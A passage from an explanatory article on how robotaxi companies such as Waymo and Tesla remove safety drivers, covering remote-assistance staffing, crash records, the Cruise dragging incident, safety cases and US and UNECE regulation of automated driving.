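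Under SAE International's rule, a car's automation level depends on the intended product, so a Cybercab prototype is Level 4 even with someone at the wheel. Tesla could reply that these cars were running its supervised software. The classification matters because NHTSA requires companies to report fewer kinds of crash at Level 2. Classifying the cars as Level 2 also keeps the Cybercab's fastest crash out of the robotaxi total. Tesla has withheld its descriptions of all four crashes, so outsiders can't tell whether the test drivers had time to act.

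### How Waymo emptied its cars

Waymo began much earlier and went more slowly. In November 2017 it announced that some of its cars in the Phoenix suburbs were driving with nobody in the driver's seat, at first with an employee in the back. It did not open driverless rides there to the general public until October 2020. In San Francisco it again started with test drivers, then carried only employees in driverless cars before opening the service to the public.

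Tesla removed its first safety monitors after seven months of service. It can cite the miles its customers have driven with related software, but those miles are evidence of how the car and driver perform together.

Waymo's remote staff advise its ADS. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, Waymo wrote that the ADS can accept or reject their proposals and that the company had never used remote driving. It described one exception, in which a specially trained agent can make a stuck car creep forward at 2 mph, with the wheels at a fixed angle, to clear a traffic lane. Waymo said it had used this only in training. The account is Waymo's own, but Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company.

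Waymo told Senator Markey that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Nobody can watch 43 cars at once, so these agents cannot be doing a test driver's job. Markey had sent 14 questions to seven companies, and none disclosed how often its staff intervene. Markey's office (2026) called this a "stunning lack of transparency". The complaint is fair, because a company that knows its intervention rate could publish it without revealing much about its technology, and changes in the rate would show whether its cars were becoming more independent.

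The staffing level also depends on cars needing help at different times. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some sent requests for confirmation first, and the requests piled up. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that nearly 1,600 cars stalled. If 70 agents were working and each car needed one minute of an agent's time, the last car would have waited about 23 minutes.

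The safety record of the driverless cars is disputed. Waymo's researchers reported far fewer serious-injury crashes than human benchmarks over 56.7 million miles, while a Hunter College analysis cited by Walford found that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire drivers. The Hunter comparison is weaker because it compares Waymo's cars across the country with drivers in one city, but Waymo has an obvious interest in the results of its own study.

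### What has to replace the driver

In January 2026 a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica, California, in front of an empty Waymo car. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before it hit the child, who had minor injuries. No remote agent could have intervened in that time. The ADS has to handle every such emergency by itself, and it also has to detect when it is going wrong, which was the test driver's other job.

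Let c be the share of its own dangerous errors that the ADS detects and makes safe, and m the share of the rest that the test driver misses. Then

share left uncorrected = (1 − c) × m

As an invented example, suppose the ADS handles 90 percent of errors and the test driver misses 5 percent of the rest (m = 0.05), so 0.5 percent of all errors go uncorrected. Once the driver leaves, m becomes 1. To keep the same result, the ADS has to handle 99.5 percent of errors by itself, which means cutting its unhandled errors from 10 percent to 0.5 percent, a twentieth of the earlier figure.

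Hardware faults are easier to handle. One computer can check that another is still sending signals, and software can compare what the cameras and the radar detect. Once a fault is detected, the car needs enough working parts to stop. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries in the southern United States, has fitted its new ones with duplicate steering, braking and computing systems, Walford reports. SAE International calls the goal a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. One of Tesla's robotaxis attempted this in January 2026 after uneven pavement punctured a tyre. It slowed and pulled over, but touched a kerb on the way.

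Misjudgments are harder to catch, since every component may be working. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) summarises a petition, which the agency began evaluating in October 2026, that alleges Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast past schools. The evidence so far is three videos, and NHTSA lists no crashes. If the allegation is true, the cars had no fault to detect and nothing to trigger a request for help, but a test driver could have seen the school-zone sign and braked.

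Even pulling over to stop can be dangerous. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its ADS misclassified the impact as a side collision and pulled over to reach a safer position, dragging her about 20 feet. A person at the wheel would very probably not have moved the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month.

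Stopped cars also get in other people's way. In July 2026 NHTSA's administrator gave developers until the end of the month to stop their cars from repeatedly interfering with emergency crews, after driverless cars had entered active emergency scenes and blocked vehicles. A test driver can understand a firefighter's wave and reverse, but an empty car has to rely on its software to recognize the gesture or wait for someone in an office to interpret it.

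### The evidence companies and regulators ask for

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company decides whether to remove the supervisor from the driver's seat. Engineers analyse what could go wrong with the hardware, the driving and the operation of the fleet, then gather evidence from closed courses, simulation and supervised driving. This evidence includes the simulated takeovers in Schwall and colleagues' study. Senior staff then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can assess the method, but they cannot check the decision because Waymo has not published its thresholds.

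Aurora likewise completed an internal safety case for ten freight routes. A company that writes and approves its own safety case has a strong incentive to find it adequate. An outside reviewer with access to the data would make the approval more credible.

American regulators' requirements differ widely. California requires the safety case and staged testing described earlier. Texas, where Tesla's empty cars operate, has required state authorisation since 2026, but a company obtains it largely by certifying that its vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if the ADS fails. Federal law has no driving test for an ADS. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and the standards in the Cybercab audit cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors. Senator Markey's office argues that remote support needs much stricter safeguards for an empty car than for one with a driver, which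 follows from the loss of the only person who could act in time.

European countries and many others require approval before sale. A UNECE working party agreed a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026 and sent it for a vote in June. Under the draft, a system must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The manufacturer must present a safety case, submit to an audit of how it manages safety, pass tests on a track and on public roads, and keep reporting problems once the cars are in use. UNECE regulations become binding about six months after adoption, so this one could not apply before early 2027. In late 2026, European approvals still followed older rules, including a UN regulation for Level 3 motorway systems and an EU regulation for fully automated vehicles in small series.
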